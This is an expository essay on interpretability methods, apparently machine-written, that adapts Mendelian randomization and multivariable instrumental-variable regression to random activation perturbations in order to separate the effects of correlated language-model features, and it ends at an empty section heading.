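# Random perturbations as instruments for separating correlated features inside a model: pruning versus principal components

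## Correlated features, instruments and the borrowed genetic method

An instrumental variable is a source of variation that affects an outcome only through a suspected cause. Epidemiologists use inherited genetic variants as instruments to test whether a trait, such as cholesterol level, contributes to a disease, a technique called Mendelian randomization. The same reasoning applies, at least in principle, inside a neural network. An experimenter adds random numbers to the network's internal state, records how its internal quantities and output change, and infers the effect of each quantity on the output. The method is most appealing when several internal quantities usually rise and fall together, because observation alone then gives little idea which of them drives the output. Nobody appears to have published a run of the whole procedure on a neural network, so the case for it has to rest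 on geneticists' measurements, experiments that test parts of it in networks, and some algebra.

### Activations, features and directions

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of several thousand numbers, called the *activation*, at each position in the text. A *feature* is a quantity that someone interpreting the model reads from an activation and takes to represent a concept, such as "the text is French".

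Suppose a model has one feature for "formal tone" and another for "legal subject matter". The two rise together across most collections of prompts, because contracts and court filings are formal and chatty prompts are seldom about law. As both features rise, the model also hedges more, writing that a clause "may be" unenforceable instead of "is". It might hedge because the tone is formal, because the subject is legal, or for both reasons. Hedging can be measured as the logit for "may" minus the logit for "is", where logits are the raw scores that the model computes for every possible next word before turning them into probabilities.

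The usual picture of how features sit inside an activation is additive. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, state it as the linear representation hypothesis: the activation $h$ is approximately a sum of fixed vectors, one per concept, each scaled by how strongly the concept is present. With $F$ for formal tone and $L$ for legal subject matter,

$$h \approx F\,u_F + L\,u_L + \text{everything else}.$$

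The vectors $u_F$ and $u_L$ are *writing directions*: adding $u_F$ to the activation raises formal tone. Getting the value of $F$ back out takes a *reading direction* $w_F$, whose inner product with the activation is

$$w_F^\top h \approx (w_F^\top u_F)\,F + (w_F^\top u_L)\,L + \dots$$

The second term is cross-talk, which occurs when legal subject matter affects the reading of formal tone. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, a situation called superposition. If they do, no set of linear readings can remove the cross-talk for every feature at once.

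The direction that reads a feature can differ from the direction that writes it. For example, in a toy case with two numbers per activation, let $u_F = (1, 0)$ be the direction for formal tone $F$ and $u_L = (0.6, 0.8)$ the direction for legal content $L$. Reading along $u_F$ gives $F + 0.6L$, so legal prompts look formal even when they are not. Reading along $w_F = (1, -0.75)$ gives $F$ alone. But adding $w_F$ to an activation doesn't change formal tone alone, because it raises $F$ by about 1.56 and lowers $L$ by about 0.94.

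Trained models show the same gap. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a continuous range of directions for each concept. The range starts at the mean difference, which is the average activation on texts that show the concept minus the average on texts that lack it. Later directions tilt further away from whatever varies widely among texts of the same class, which ought to make them better detectors. They used every direction both to detect the concept and to steer the model towards it, and they held the disturbance to predictions on neutral text fixed so that no direction could steer better just by being applied more strongly. For truthfulness and sentiment, in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of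 layer, model and concept.

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, studied the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between positions in the text. In all three models they tried, they found directions that detect a concept very well but suppress it when added. Adding such a direction necessarily raises the reading at the head, yet the concept becomes weaker in the output. A higher reading alone is therefore weak evidence that the concept has become stronger in what the model writes.

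Many candidate features come from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a trained dictionary that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries out of a very large stock. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form, which in the notation used here is

$$f(h) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}f(h) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

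where $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ acts as a reading direction and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ as a writing direction, so the SAE has room for the difference between the two. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction $\hat h$ that uses few nonzero entries.

Neither goal depends on which feature causes hedging, and pursuing them may not even yield separate entries for two features that occur together. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always co-occur in the activations. Features in real text usually overlap only partly, which makes them easier to separate. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with controlled correlations between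 concepts, such as positive sentiment and scientific subject matter, then trained SAEs and probes (simple classifiers that read a concept from the activation) on these sentences. The probes identified the concepts about equally well at correlations up to 0.5 and less well above that.

Single neurons can serve as features too. Interpretability researchers had mostly moved away from them because one neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs. But Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The instrument method works with any feature the experimenter can read from the activation, and it adds a different grade of evidence. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels, separating the claim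 that some decoder can read a feature from the claim that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the supposed pathway.

### Confounding and the single instrument

Suppose an experimenter records formal tone and hedging over ten thousand prompts and finds that they rise together. Formal tone could be causing the hedging, or it could have no effect while a third factor, called a *confounder*, raises both. The obvious candidate here is legal subject matter, and another is how much the user stands to lose from a wrong answer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that an activation may accurately predict that a model will refuse a request, even though the cause is another concept, present in earlier layers, that affects both the activation and the refusal.

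An instrument gets round confounders without anyone having to list them. Write the hedging score as

$$Y = \theta X + U,$$

where $X$ is formal tone (the *exposure*), $\theta$ is its effect on the outcome $Y$, and $U$ collects everything else that bears on hedging. Over ordinary prompts $X$ and $U$ move together, which is the whole trouble. Now let the experimenter toss a coin for each prompt, and add a small fixed vector to the activation if it lands heads ($z=1$) and nothing if it lands tails ($z=0$). The coin has no connection with the prompt, so $U$ has the same average in both groups and cancels when one subtracts:

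$$\theta = \frac{E[Y \mid z=1] - E[Y \mid z=0]}{E[X \mid z=1] - E[X \mid z=0]}.$$

The numerator is the instrument's effect on the outcome (the *reduced form*), and the denominator is its effect on the exposure (the *first stage*). If heads raises formal tone by 0.5 on average and the hedging score by 0.2, the estimated effect of formal tone on the hedging score is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 per unit.

The cancellation depends on three conditions, which Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out for genetics in *Mendelian Randomization Methods for Causal Inference*. *Relevance* means the instrument is associated with the exposure; without it the denominator is zero. *Independence* means the instrument has no association with the confounders. *Exclusion* means the instrument affects the outcome only through the exposure. They note that, in general, data can test only relevance. The coin toss guarantees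 independence by design, but it does not guarantee exclusion. Suppose the added vector also raises legal subject matter by 0.4, legal subject matter raises the hedging score by 0.5 per unit, and formal tone has no effect on the score. The hedging score still rises by 0.2 and the ratio is still 0.4, but the whole effect comes from legal subject matter.

Estimating the size of the effect requires one more assumption, the simplest being that a unit of exposure changes the outcome by the same amount in every case. Where that fails, Yao and colleagues show that the ratio can still be interpreted more narrowly under other assumptions, for example as the average effect among the cases whose exposure the instrument changes. This problem is easier to handle in a network than in a population. If the experimenter reads formal tone linearly from the same activation that receives the vector, the reading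 shifts by the same amount on every prompt, and the ratio is a plain average of the effect over prompts, provided exclusion holds. An SAE feature may not shift uniformly, because ReLU may hold it at zero on prompts where the concept is absent.

### The genetic lottery

Researchers cannot randomly assign people a lifelong cholesterol level, but inheritance comes close to doing so. People carry two copies of most genes and pass one of the two to each child at random. For example, variants in the gene for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation in the blood, shift the protein's level, and epidemiologists have used them to test whether the protein affects blood pressure. If it does, people who inherited the variants for a higher level should have different blood pressure, on average, from other people, regardless of diet or income.

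Genetic variants are randomly assigned among siblings, but only roughly so among unrelated people. Ancestry groups differ in the variants they carry and in how they live, people tend to choose partners who resemble them, and parents provide a home environment as well as genes. All of these can violate the independence assumption. The exclusion assumption fails when a variant affects the disease through a biological route that bypasses the trait under study. Geneticists call this horizontal pleiotropy, and Yao and colleagues describe it as widespread.

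One common form of pleiotropy occurs when traits share variants. *Disentangling the effects of traits with shared clustered genetic predictors* (Batool, Patel et al., 2022) notes that variants predicting fat-free body mass but not fat mass are hard to find. A variant that predicts both violates exclusion if it is used as an instrument for fat-free mass alone, just as the vector above did when it moved legal subject matter along with formal tone. *Multivariable Mendelian randomization* (MVMR) treats both traits as exposures and estimates their effects jointly from many variants that move them in different proportions. Each estimate is the direct effect of changing one trait while the others stay fixed. MVMR also adapts the instrument conditions to several traits. Each variant must be associated with at least one of the traits and each trait with at least one variant, no variant may be associated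 with the outcome through a confounder, and any effect of a variant on the outcome must run through the listed traits. MVMR studies have suggested that fat mass, rather than fat-free mass, influences cardiovascular disease.

Another difficulty is that parents pass on chromosomes in long stretches, so variants that lie close together tend to be inherited together. Geneticists call this correlation *linkage disequilibrium*. It matters most when all the usable variants lie in a single region that affects several traits. For example, variants in the interleukin-1 receptor cluster are associated with several proteins and several autoimmune diseases, so it is difficult to tell which protein is responsible.

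Batool and colleagues simulated 100 variants in one region, of which five influenced a first trait, five a second and five a third, while the other 85 influenced none. The correlations between variants were moderate, mostly between about −0.1 and 0.6, but this linkage was enough that typically all 100 variants showed a statistically convincing association with all three traits. Analysts respond to linkage either by *pruning*, which keeps a subset of variants with low mutual correlation, or by compressing the whole set into a few uncorrelated *principal components*.

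### From genomes to activations

In a network, one run of the model on one prompt corresponds to a person. The experimenter draws a random vector $z$, the *perturbation*, and adds it to the activation. The components of $z$ correspond to the many variants that a person carries.

| Mendelian randomization | Perturbing a network |
|---|---|
| Person | One run of the model on one prompt |
| Genetic variant | Random perturbation (one component of $z$) |
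| Allotment at conception | The experimenter's random draw |
| Trait, such as fat mass | Feature, such as formal tone |
| Disease | Behaviour, such as hedged answers |
| Linkage disequilibrium | Correlation between components of the perturbation |
| Confounders, such as diet and income | The prompt's content and the rest of the model's computation |
| Horizontal pleiotropy | An effect on behaviour that bypasses the measured features |

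The main difference from genetics is that the experimenter draws the perturbations and can choose their correlations, whereas geneticists must work with whatever linkage exists among their variants. If the experimenter drew all the components of the perturbations independently, much of the reason for pruning or principal components would seem to go away.

The problem does not go away entirely, because uncorrelated perturbations can still move two features together. A perturbation $z$ changes the linear reading of formal tone by $w_F^\top z$ and that of legal subject matter by $w_L^\top z$. If the components of $z$ are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between these two changes equals the cosine of the angle between the reading directions. If the directions are at right angles, the changes are uncorrelated, however often formality and law appear in the same prompts. If the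 cosine is 0.99, nearly every draw that raises one reading raises the other in almost fixed proportion, and the features are effectively *collinear* for this method. The correlation therefore depends on the reading directions and the choice of perturbations. How often formality and law occur together in text matters only to the extent that it shaped those directions or distorted the estimates of them.

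Two questions about the borrowed method remain. Can it separate the effect of formal tone on hedging from the effect of legal subject matter when the perturbations change both almost together? And when is a random perturbation not a valid instrument, given that a random draw ensures independence but not exclusion?

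## What observation and single-feature edits leave unsettled

Random perturbations are useful because simpler methods can't reliably separate correlated features, such as formal tone and legal subject matter. Interpretability researchers mostly either record features and behaviour over many prompts and look for associations, or change one feature and measure the effect on the output. An association may not predict what an edit would do. Making the edit shows its effect directly, but it usually changes several features at once, so researchers can't tell from the result which feature was responsible.

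### What a record of prompts can establish

Suppose formal tone $F$ and legal subject matter $L$ had the same value on every recorded prompt. Then "hedging rises by 0.4 per unit of formal tone" and "hedging rises by 0.4 per unit of legal subject matter" would fit the record equally well. But if an edit raised formal tone alone by one unit, hedging would rise by 0.4 under the first account and stay the same under the second. More prompts of the same kind would not show which account is right. Joshi and colleagues similarly point out that nobody can test whether sentiment and topic vary independently without observing settings where only one of them changes.

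Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version. Let $m(h)$ stand for the rest of the network, the function that turns the activation $h$ into the measured output. Take the activations $h_1$ and $h_2$ from two prompts, and a unit vector $v$ at right angles to the difference between them. For any number $t$, define

$$m_t(h) = m(h) + t\,v^\top(h - h_1).$$

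The added term is zero at both $h_1$ and $h_2$, so $m$ and $m_t$ give the same outputs on both prompts, and every correlation, significance test or fitted slope computed from the record is the same. But adding $\varepsilon v$ to the activation changes $m_t$ by $\varepsilon t$ more than it changes $m$. Since $t$ can be any number, the record is compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. The same holds for any number of prompts, as long as the edit is not an exact weighted sum of differences between recorded activations.

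With enough varied prompts, those differences can span the whole activation space, and the argument no longer applies. Guo and colleagues report that, in the median case, over 99.9% of a steering edit lay outside the span of the differences they observed. That figure depends heavily on their design. They compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length, and no group used for evaluation had more than eleven prompts, so the differences covered at most ten dimensions out of hundreds or thousands. The theorem also treats $m$ as unknown, so it limits only the use of a record on its own. Anyone with the model's weights can compute how $m$ responds.

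### Why a probe misjudges an edit

The usual way to get from association to prediction is a linear probe, here a straight line fitted to predict the output from the feature's value. Multiplying the line's slope by the change that an edit makes to the feature gives what Guo and colleagues call the *probe-implied change*, $\rho$. They compare it with the *intervention attribution*,

$$\alpha = E\left[\delta(h)^\top \nabla m(h)\right],$$

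where $\delta(h)$ is the vector that the edit adds on a given prompt and $\nabla m(h)$ is the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each number in the activation. The attribution is the effect the edit would have if the output kept changing at its initial rate. The gap between the two splits exactly into three terms:

$$\rho - \alpha = S + O - C.$$

The *Stein residual* $S$ appears when the output follows a curve and the probe fits a line. Let the activation be a single number, equal to −1 on half the prompts and 1 on the rest, and let the output be its cube. The probe's line through the two points has slope 1, but the curve's slope is 3 at both. Adding a small amount to the activation therefore changes the output about three times as much as the probe implies.

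The *omitted-variable term* $O$ matters most for correlated features. For example, if the activation is two numbers that are always equal and the output is the second, a probe on the first number has a slope of 1, but editing that number alone doesn't change the output. The same would happen with formal tone if only the correlated feature, legal subject matter, affected the output.

The same thing happens in less extreme form whenever features overlap. As a probe's score rises from prompt to prompt, the activation shifts along a *pattern* that includes everything correlated with the score, while an edit shifts it only along the chosen vector. For a probe with direction $w$, this pattern is proportional to $\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker derive the pattern for the Fisher discriminant, the direction that best separates two classes relative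 to the spread within them. The pattern is the difference between the class means, which is a different vector from the discriminant. This helps explain why the best detector need not be the best direction for steering.

The *edit–gradient covariance* $C$ is nonzero when the prompts that get the largest edits are also unusually sensitive, or unusually insensitive, to being edited. It matters for *ablation*, which sets a feature to zero and so makes the largest edits where the feature is most active. Suppose the activation $h$ is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the rest, and the output is $h^2/4$. The average edit is −1 and the probe's slope is ½, so the probe implies a change of −½. But ablation only changes the activations at 2, where the curve's slope is 1, so the attribution is −1. Full ablation lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts, an average change of −½. In this toy case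 the probe happens to match that change, while the attribution overshoots because it extrapolates from the slope at the start of the edit.

### The comparison in four models

Guo and colleagues tested both predictions on GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, each with an SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks included naming a country's capital, giving an antonym and adding two numbers. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on a separate 1,755, using the log-probability of the correct answer as the output. They then ablated one feature at a time. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe did so in 17–35%.

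That is worse than chance, partly because the probe read each feature only at the last position of the prompt. When the feature was inactive there, the probe predicted no change, which was scored as a wrong sign. Guo and colleagues also fitted probes to features averaged over all positions. Those probes almost never missed an edit completely, but they still disagreed with the attribution's sign in 16–54% of cases and typically overstated its size several times over. A better-placed probe would probably reduce the disagreement but not eliminate it.

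The differences in size were even larger. For the features with the steepest probe slopes, the slope was typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect of steering. The attribution, by contrast, was almost exact and had the right sign in all 380 cases. These steering steps were small, a quarter of a standard deviation of the feature's reading. When the researchers pushed features by five times their maximum observed activation, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for most of the features chosen by their main selection method.

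Picking features by association can mislead, as one prompt shows. Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A feature-importance method based on activations and outputs ranked one SAE feature first out of 39 and another 23rd. Ablating the top feature changed the activation four times as much as ablating the other, but moved the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd feature raised it to 0.403. The gradient-based predictions were close to both results. Guo and colleagues picked the example afterwards by a rule that required a case favourable to gradients, so it provides little evidence of how common the problem is.

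Other work suggests that it is common. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored SAE features in two Gemma 2 models on how well each feature tracks particular words in the input and how much amplifying it promotes its associated words in the output. Few features scored high on both. One feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it had no useful effect before the model began repeating "school". Discarding features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective on a standard benchmark.

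### What a single edit measures

Editing a feature, rather than only observing it, shows whether that edit changes the behaviour, but not by itself whether formal tone is responsible. Cross-talk affects edits as well as readings, so adding $u_F$ also shifts the reading of legal subject matter unless $u_F$ and $w_L$ are at right angles. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the smallest example of why superposition makes this unavoidable: three independent concepts cannot all be at right angles in two dimensions, so changing one affects others.

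*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) points out that steering along the direction a probe uses to read a concept can also change other concepts. Mueller and colleagues found that steering had side effects even among features whose correlations suggested they were well separated.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the same unit vector reads and writes each feature, and that the vectors for formal tone and legal subject matter have a cosine of 0.9. Adding the formal-tone vector raises $F$ by 1 and $L$ by 0.9. If the hedging score then rises by 0.40, and only these two features affect it, their effects per unit satisfy

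$$\theta_F + 0.9\,\theta_L = 0.40.$$

Formal tone could have an effect of 0.40 and legal subject matter none, legal subject matter could have an effect of 0.44 and formal tone none, or each could have an effect of 0.21. The steering result would be the same in all three cases, so we can attribute it to the direction but not yet to a particular feature.

A second edit, along the legal vector, gives another equation, in which $0.9\,\theta_F + \theta_L$ equals the measured effect of that edit. If that effect is 0.36, formal tone accounts for the entire effect, and if it is 0.44, legal subject matter does. A difference of 0.08 thus separates opposite conclusions, and an error of 0.01 in the second measurement shifts each estimate by about 0.05, in opposite directions.

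The experimenter could instead build an edit that raises formal tone by 1 and leaves the legal reading unchanged. Within the plane of the two vectors, that edit must be about 2.3 times as long as the original. Infinitely many edits outside the plane also meet both requirements, but they have the same effect on hedging only if nothing else they change affects it.

Editing even one SAE feature can change which features are selected later in the network. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied SAEs that keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. In five pairs of public SAEs on small Pythia models, zeroing one feature changed which features the SAE at the next layer selected in 74–89% of cases. In one pair, a gradient-based forecast that ignored these changes had a median error of 74% of the true change in feature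 values. Recomputing the selection reduced the error to 12%.

The more accurate forecast of the features gave a worse forecast of the model's output on a test of subject–verb agreement. Li found that the features entering and leaving the selection implied a larger change in the activation than had actually occurred. Some of the turnover in features therefore comes from how the SAE describes the activation, so the number of changed features doesn't reliably show how far an edit has spread.

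### The case for gradients and exact edits

Instruments are not obviously needed here. Epidemiologists need them because they cannot observe the same person with two different genomes, but an experimenter can run the same prompt with and without an edit. Everything upstream of the edit stays identical, so no confounder can explain the difference between the two runs. Gradients are also more efficient than random perturbations, because one backward pass gives the output's rate of change along every direction in the activation, while one run with a random perturbation gives a single number.

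Researchers already use both tools to find the parts of a network that matter for a behaviour. *Activation patching* replaces one component's activation with its value from another prompt and measures how the output changes. It needs a separate run for every component and prompt. *Attribution patching* estimates the effects of all these replacements at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient.

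The shortcut can be inaccurate. In an early test, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reported only a weak correlation between the estimated and measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), with the estimates about twice too large on average. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace the main error to curvature in the rest of the network. For an edit $\delta$, the true effect is

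$$m(h+\delta) - m(h) = \delta^\top\nabla m(h) + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top\nabla^2 m(h)\,\delta + \text{smaller terms},$$

and attribution patching keeps only the first term on the right. Across 14 combinations of model and task, its average error on the five most influential components ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread in true effects. Adding the second term in five small steps reduced the error from 20% to 4% for Llama 3.1 8B on a task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence. On factual recall it only went from 53% to 49%.

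A few exact measurements can also correct the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt. By measuring it on some prompts and correcting the estimates for others, they reduced the error in average effects by 75–79% on factual completion. An experimenter who cares about only a few features can skip the estimates and make every edit directly. The failures of attribution patching are therefore a reason to check gradients against real edits, but not a reason to prefer random perturbations.

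As a matter of measurement, then, the objection succeeds. It leaves the division of the effect where it was. If both features are linear readings of the activation, their effects enter the gradient as

$$\nabla m = \theta_F\,w_F + \theta_L\,w_L + r,$$

where $r$ is the part of the gradient that neither feature accounts for. Calculus supplies the left-hand side. The right-hand side is a model of which features matter, and the gradient does not determine that list.

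Suppose the gradient lies in the plane of the two earlier vectors, which have a cosine of 0.9, and gives an effect of exactly 0.40 along each. If formal tone and legal subject matter are the only features on the list, each has an effect of 0.21. But if the list also includes a third feature, "professional register", whose reading direction lies midway between the other two, then an effect of 0.41 for professional register and zero for the others gives exactly the same gradient. Measuring the gradient more precisely cannot show which account is correct.

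Random perturbations do not remove that ambiguity either. Small perturbations drawn equally in all directions recover the gradient, so for a differentiable output the two approaches should agree, and the gradient takes less computation. The way genetics models several explanatory variables jointly can usefully carry over. Multivariable Mendelian randomization (MVMR) includes checks for whether the exposures can be distinguished in the data and whether some of the effect bypasses them. A researcher can apply the same joint model to gradients or to a set of exact edits.

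Random draws are most useful when the output has no convenient gradient. Guo and colleagues measured the log-probability of a fixed answer, which changes smoothly with the activation. Suppose the behaviour is instead the number of hedged claims in a 300-word reply, as counted by a human grader. The model samples the reply one word at a time, so a tiny change in the activation either leaves the text unchanged or switches a word and changes the rest of the reply. The count for a single reply is therefore flat almost everywhere, with jumps in between, and differentiating it is no use.

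The *average* count over many replies varies smoothly, and someone with access to the model's weights can estimate its gradient by multiplying the gradient of each reply's log-probability by that reply's score and averaging the results. That estimate is also noisy, and it requires a backward pass through every sampled reply. The instrument method needs only forward runs and a score for each reply. Random sampling and inconsistent grading make its estimates less precise, but they do not bias them as long as the grader doesn't know which perturbation produced the text.

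## Estimating the effects of several features from random perturbations

An experimenter can add many random vectors to the activation, record how much the two readings and the hedging score change, and then use regression to estimate how much formal tone and legal subject matter each contribute to the change in hedging.

Researchers already add this kind of noise for other purposes. *APEX* (2026) describes running a model repeatedly with Gaussian noise added to its activations after every layer, with the input and weights fixed, to see how stable its predictions are. The instrument method should add noise at only one layer, because noise added downstream of the features can change the output without passing through them.

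### Deriving the estimator

Suppose the activation $h$ has $d$ numbers and the experimenter reads $K$ features from it. Stack the reading directions as the rows of a $K \times d$ matrix $W$, so that the readings are $Wh$. Now draw a perturbation $z$ with mean zero and covariance matrix $C$, which lists the variance of each component of $z$ and the covariance of each pair. Adding $z$ to the activation changes the readings by exactly

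$$\Delta X = Wz.$$

If $z$ is small, the measured behaviour changes by approximately

$$\Delta Y \approx g^\top z,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the behaviour, averaged over prompts. The aim is to find the vector of effects $\theta$ for which $\Delta Y = \theta^\top \Delta X$, or comes as close to it as possible.

The standard tool is *two-stage least squares*. The first stage regresses each feature on the components of $z$ and keeps the fitted values, which contain only the part of the feature's movement that the perturbation caused. The second stage regresses the behaviour on all the fitted values together. Here the first stage recovers $W$, so the fitted values are $Wz$. The second stage is an ordinary regression, and its coefficients equal the inverse of the predictors' covariance matrix times their covariances with the outcome. The predictors $Wz$ have covariance matrix $WCW^\top$,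 and their covariances with $g^\top z$ are $WCg$. Therefore

$$\hat\theta = (WCW^\top)^{-1}\,WCg.$$

With one feature this reduces to $w^\top C g \,/\, w^\top C w$, a version of the coin-toss ratio for continuous perturbations.

If the features are linear functions of the perturbed activation, the experimenter knows $Wz$ without estimating it, and the two stages reduce to a single regression of $\Delta Y$ on $\Delta X$. The first stage is useful when the features are later in the network, or when they come from an SAE whose response to $z$ varies between prompts.

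Now suppose that the perturbation affects hedging only through the listed features, and that their effects are linear. Then the gradient is a weighted sum of the reading directions, $g = W^\top\theta$, and substituting gives

$$\hat\theta = (WCW^\top)^{-1}\,WCW^\top\theta = \theta.$$

The covariance $C$ has dropped out of the formula, so two experimenters who draw their perturbations from quite different distributions should get the same effects, apart from sampling error. This assumes that the gradient $g$ lies in the span of the reading directions, which is demanding because $g$ may have thousands of entries and $\theta$ only two. Otherwise, $C$ generally stays in the formula and the estimate can be biased.

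As in MVMR, each entry of $\theta$ is a direct effect, meaning the effect of one feature while the others stay fixed. *An examination of multivariable Mendelian randomization* (Sanderson, Davey Smith and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this with the total effect, which a valid analysis of one trait estimates and which includes the trait's effects through other traits.

### Two features with a cosine of 0.9

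Take activations with two numbers, and let the reading directions for formal tone and legal subject matter be

$$w_F = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_L = (0.9,\ 0.436).$$

Both feature directions have length 1, and their cosine is 0.9. Let the gradient of the hedging score be $g = (1, 0)$, so that only formal tone affects hedging, with an effect of 1 per unit.

An experimenter who draws independent components of equal variance and tests legal subject matter by itself gets an estimated effect of $w_L^\top g / w_L^\top w_L = 0.9$, which looks strong although the true effect is zero. Testing formal tone by itself gives 1.

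For the joint estimate, the pieces are

$$WW^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Wg = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0.9\end{pmatrix},$$

and solving gives $\hat\theta_F = (1 - 0.81)/0.19 = 1$ and $\hat\theta_L = (0.9 - 0.9)/0.19 = 0$.

Adding 0.1 to the first component raises formal tone by 0.1, legal subject matter by 0.09 and hedging by 0.1, so either formal tone or legal subject matter could explain the increase in hedging. Adding 0.1 to the second component raises legal subject matter by about 0.044 and leaves formal tone and hedging unchanged. Legal subject matter therefore has no effect on hedging, and the increase from the first component must come from formal tone. The second component makes it possible to estimate formal tone's effect because it changes legal subject matter without changing formal tone. For the same reason, Sanderson and colleagues advise against dropping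 genetic variants that are strongly associated with only one of the traits, which would reduce precision.

Changing how the experimenter draws the perturbations changes the separate test of legal subject matter but not the joint estimate:

| Distribution of the two components | Legal subject matter tested alone | Joint estimate (formal, legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, equal variances | 0.90 | (1, 0) |
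| Independent, first has four times the variance | 1.05 | (1, 0) |
| Independent, second has four times the variance | 0.57 | (1, 0) |
| Equal variances, correlation 0.9 | 0.76 | (1, 0) |

A single-feature estimate that moves when the perturbations change is thus a sign that something else is carrying part of the effect.

### The same estimate from summary data

Geneticists often have no access to records of individual people. They work instead from published tables that give each variant's association with each trait and with the disease. In this form, MVMR is a regression in which every variant is one data point. For variant $j$, Sanderson and colleagues write

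$$\hat\Gamma_j = \theta_1\hat\pi_{1j} + \theta_2\hat\pi_{2j} + \varepsilon_j,$$

where $\hat\Gamma_j$ is the variant's association with the disease, $\hat\pi_{1j}$ and $\hat\pi_{2j}$ are its associations with the two traits, and $\varepsilon_j$ is an error. There is no intercept, because a variant that moves neither trait should not move the disease.

In a network, component $j$ of the perturbation plays the part of variant $j$. If the components are independent, its association with a feature is entry $j$ of that feature's reading direction, and its association with the behaviour is entry $j$ of the gradient. The two-number example then supplies two data points:

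$$1 = \theta_F + 0.9\,\theta_L, \qquad 0 = 0.436\,\theta_L.$$

With correlated components, each association also picks up the effects of the components that move along with it, and the errors are correlated too. Batool and colleagues give the general form,

$$\hat\theta = \left(\hat\beta_X^\top \Sigma^{-1}\hat\beta_X\right)^{-1}\hat\beta_X^\top \Sigma^{-1}\hat\beta_Y,$$

where $\hat\beta_X$ holds the associations with the traits, $\hat\beta_Y$ those with the outcome, and $\Sigma$ combines the outcome associations' standard errors with the correlations between variants. Suppose no single component explains much of the variation in the behaviour, so that each standard error is inversely proportional to the component's standard deviation. Substituting $C$, $W$ and $g$ then turns this formula into the two-stage one.

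With the summary form, an experimenter could measure how perturbations change the features in one set of runs and how they change the behaviour in another, as geneticists do when the trait and disease data come from different groups of people. This would help when a human has to grade every reply, because the second set could be much smaller than the first.

### How the estimate relates to the gradient

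So far the derivation has treated the behaviour as linear in $z$. For Gaussian perturbations, the regression coefficients still have a definite meaning when it is curved. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, compared two ways of explaining a model's prediction. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over random points near the input. The other method, a variant of LIME, fits a linear model to the outputs at such points. With Gaussian points the two give the same answer on average. The theorem concerns functions of a vector, so the activation can take the place of the input:

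$$C^{-1}\operatorname{Cov}\big(z,\ m(h+z)\big) = E\big[\nabla m(h+z)\big],$$

where $m$ is the rest of the network. The left side is what a regression of the output on the perturbation estimates. The right side is the gradient averaged over the cloud of perturbed activations. The proof uses a result called Stein's lemma and works for any invertible $C$.

For example, suppose the activation is a single number equal to 1 and the output is its cube, so the gradient is 3. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a regression slope of 3.03, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives a slope of 6, because the larger noise reaches points where the curve is much steeper. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves that the smoothed gradient approaches the ordinary gradient as the noise shrinks to zero.

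If the noise is also equally strong in all directions, $C$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the estimator becomes

$$\hat\theta = (WW^\top)^{-1}Wg.$$

This is an ordinary regression of the gradient on the reading directions, with each of the $d$ coordinates as one observation.

Agarwal and colleagues also derive upper bounds on the number of samples each of their two methods needs to get close to the value it converges to. The bound for averaging gradients grows only with the logarithm of the dimension, while the bound for fitting a line to outputs grows slightly faster than the dimension. In their experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than these bounds, though averaging gradients still converged faster. An experimenter who wants only the effects of two features can skip the full gradient and regress the output on the two readings directly.

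The regression still gives a usable slope when the output jumps, as the count of hedged claims does. Suppose the output is 0 below a threshold and 1 above it, and the activation sits 0.5 below the threshold. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist, so averaging gradients gives zero. With noise of standard deviation 1, the regression slope is about 0.35, which is the rate at which the *average* output rises as the activation moves towards the threshold.

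### When the data determine each effect

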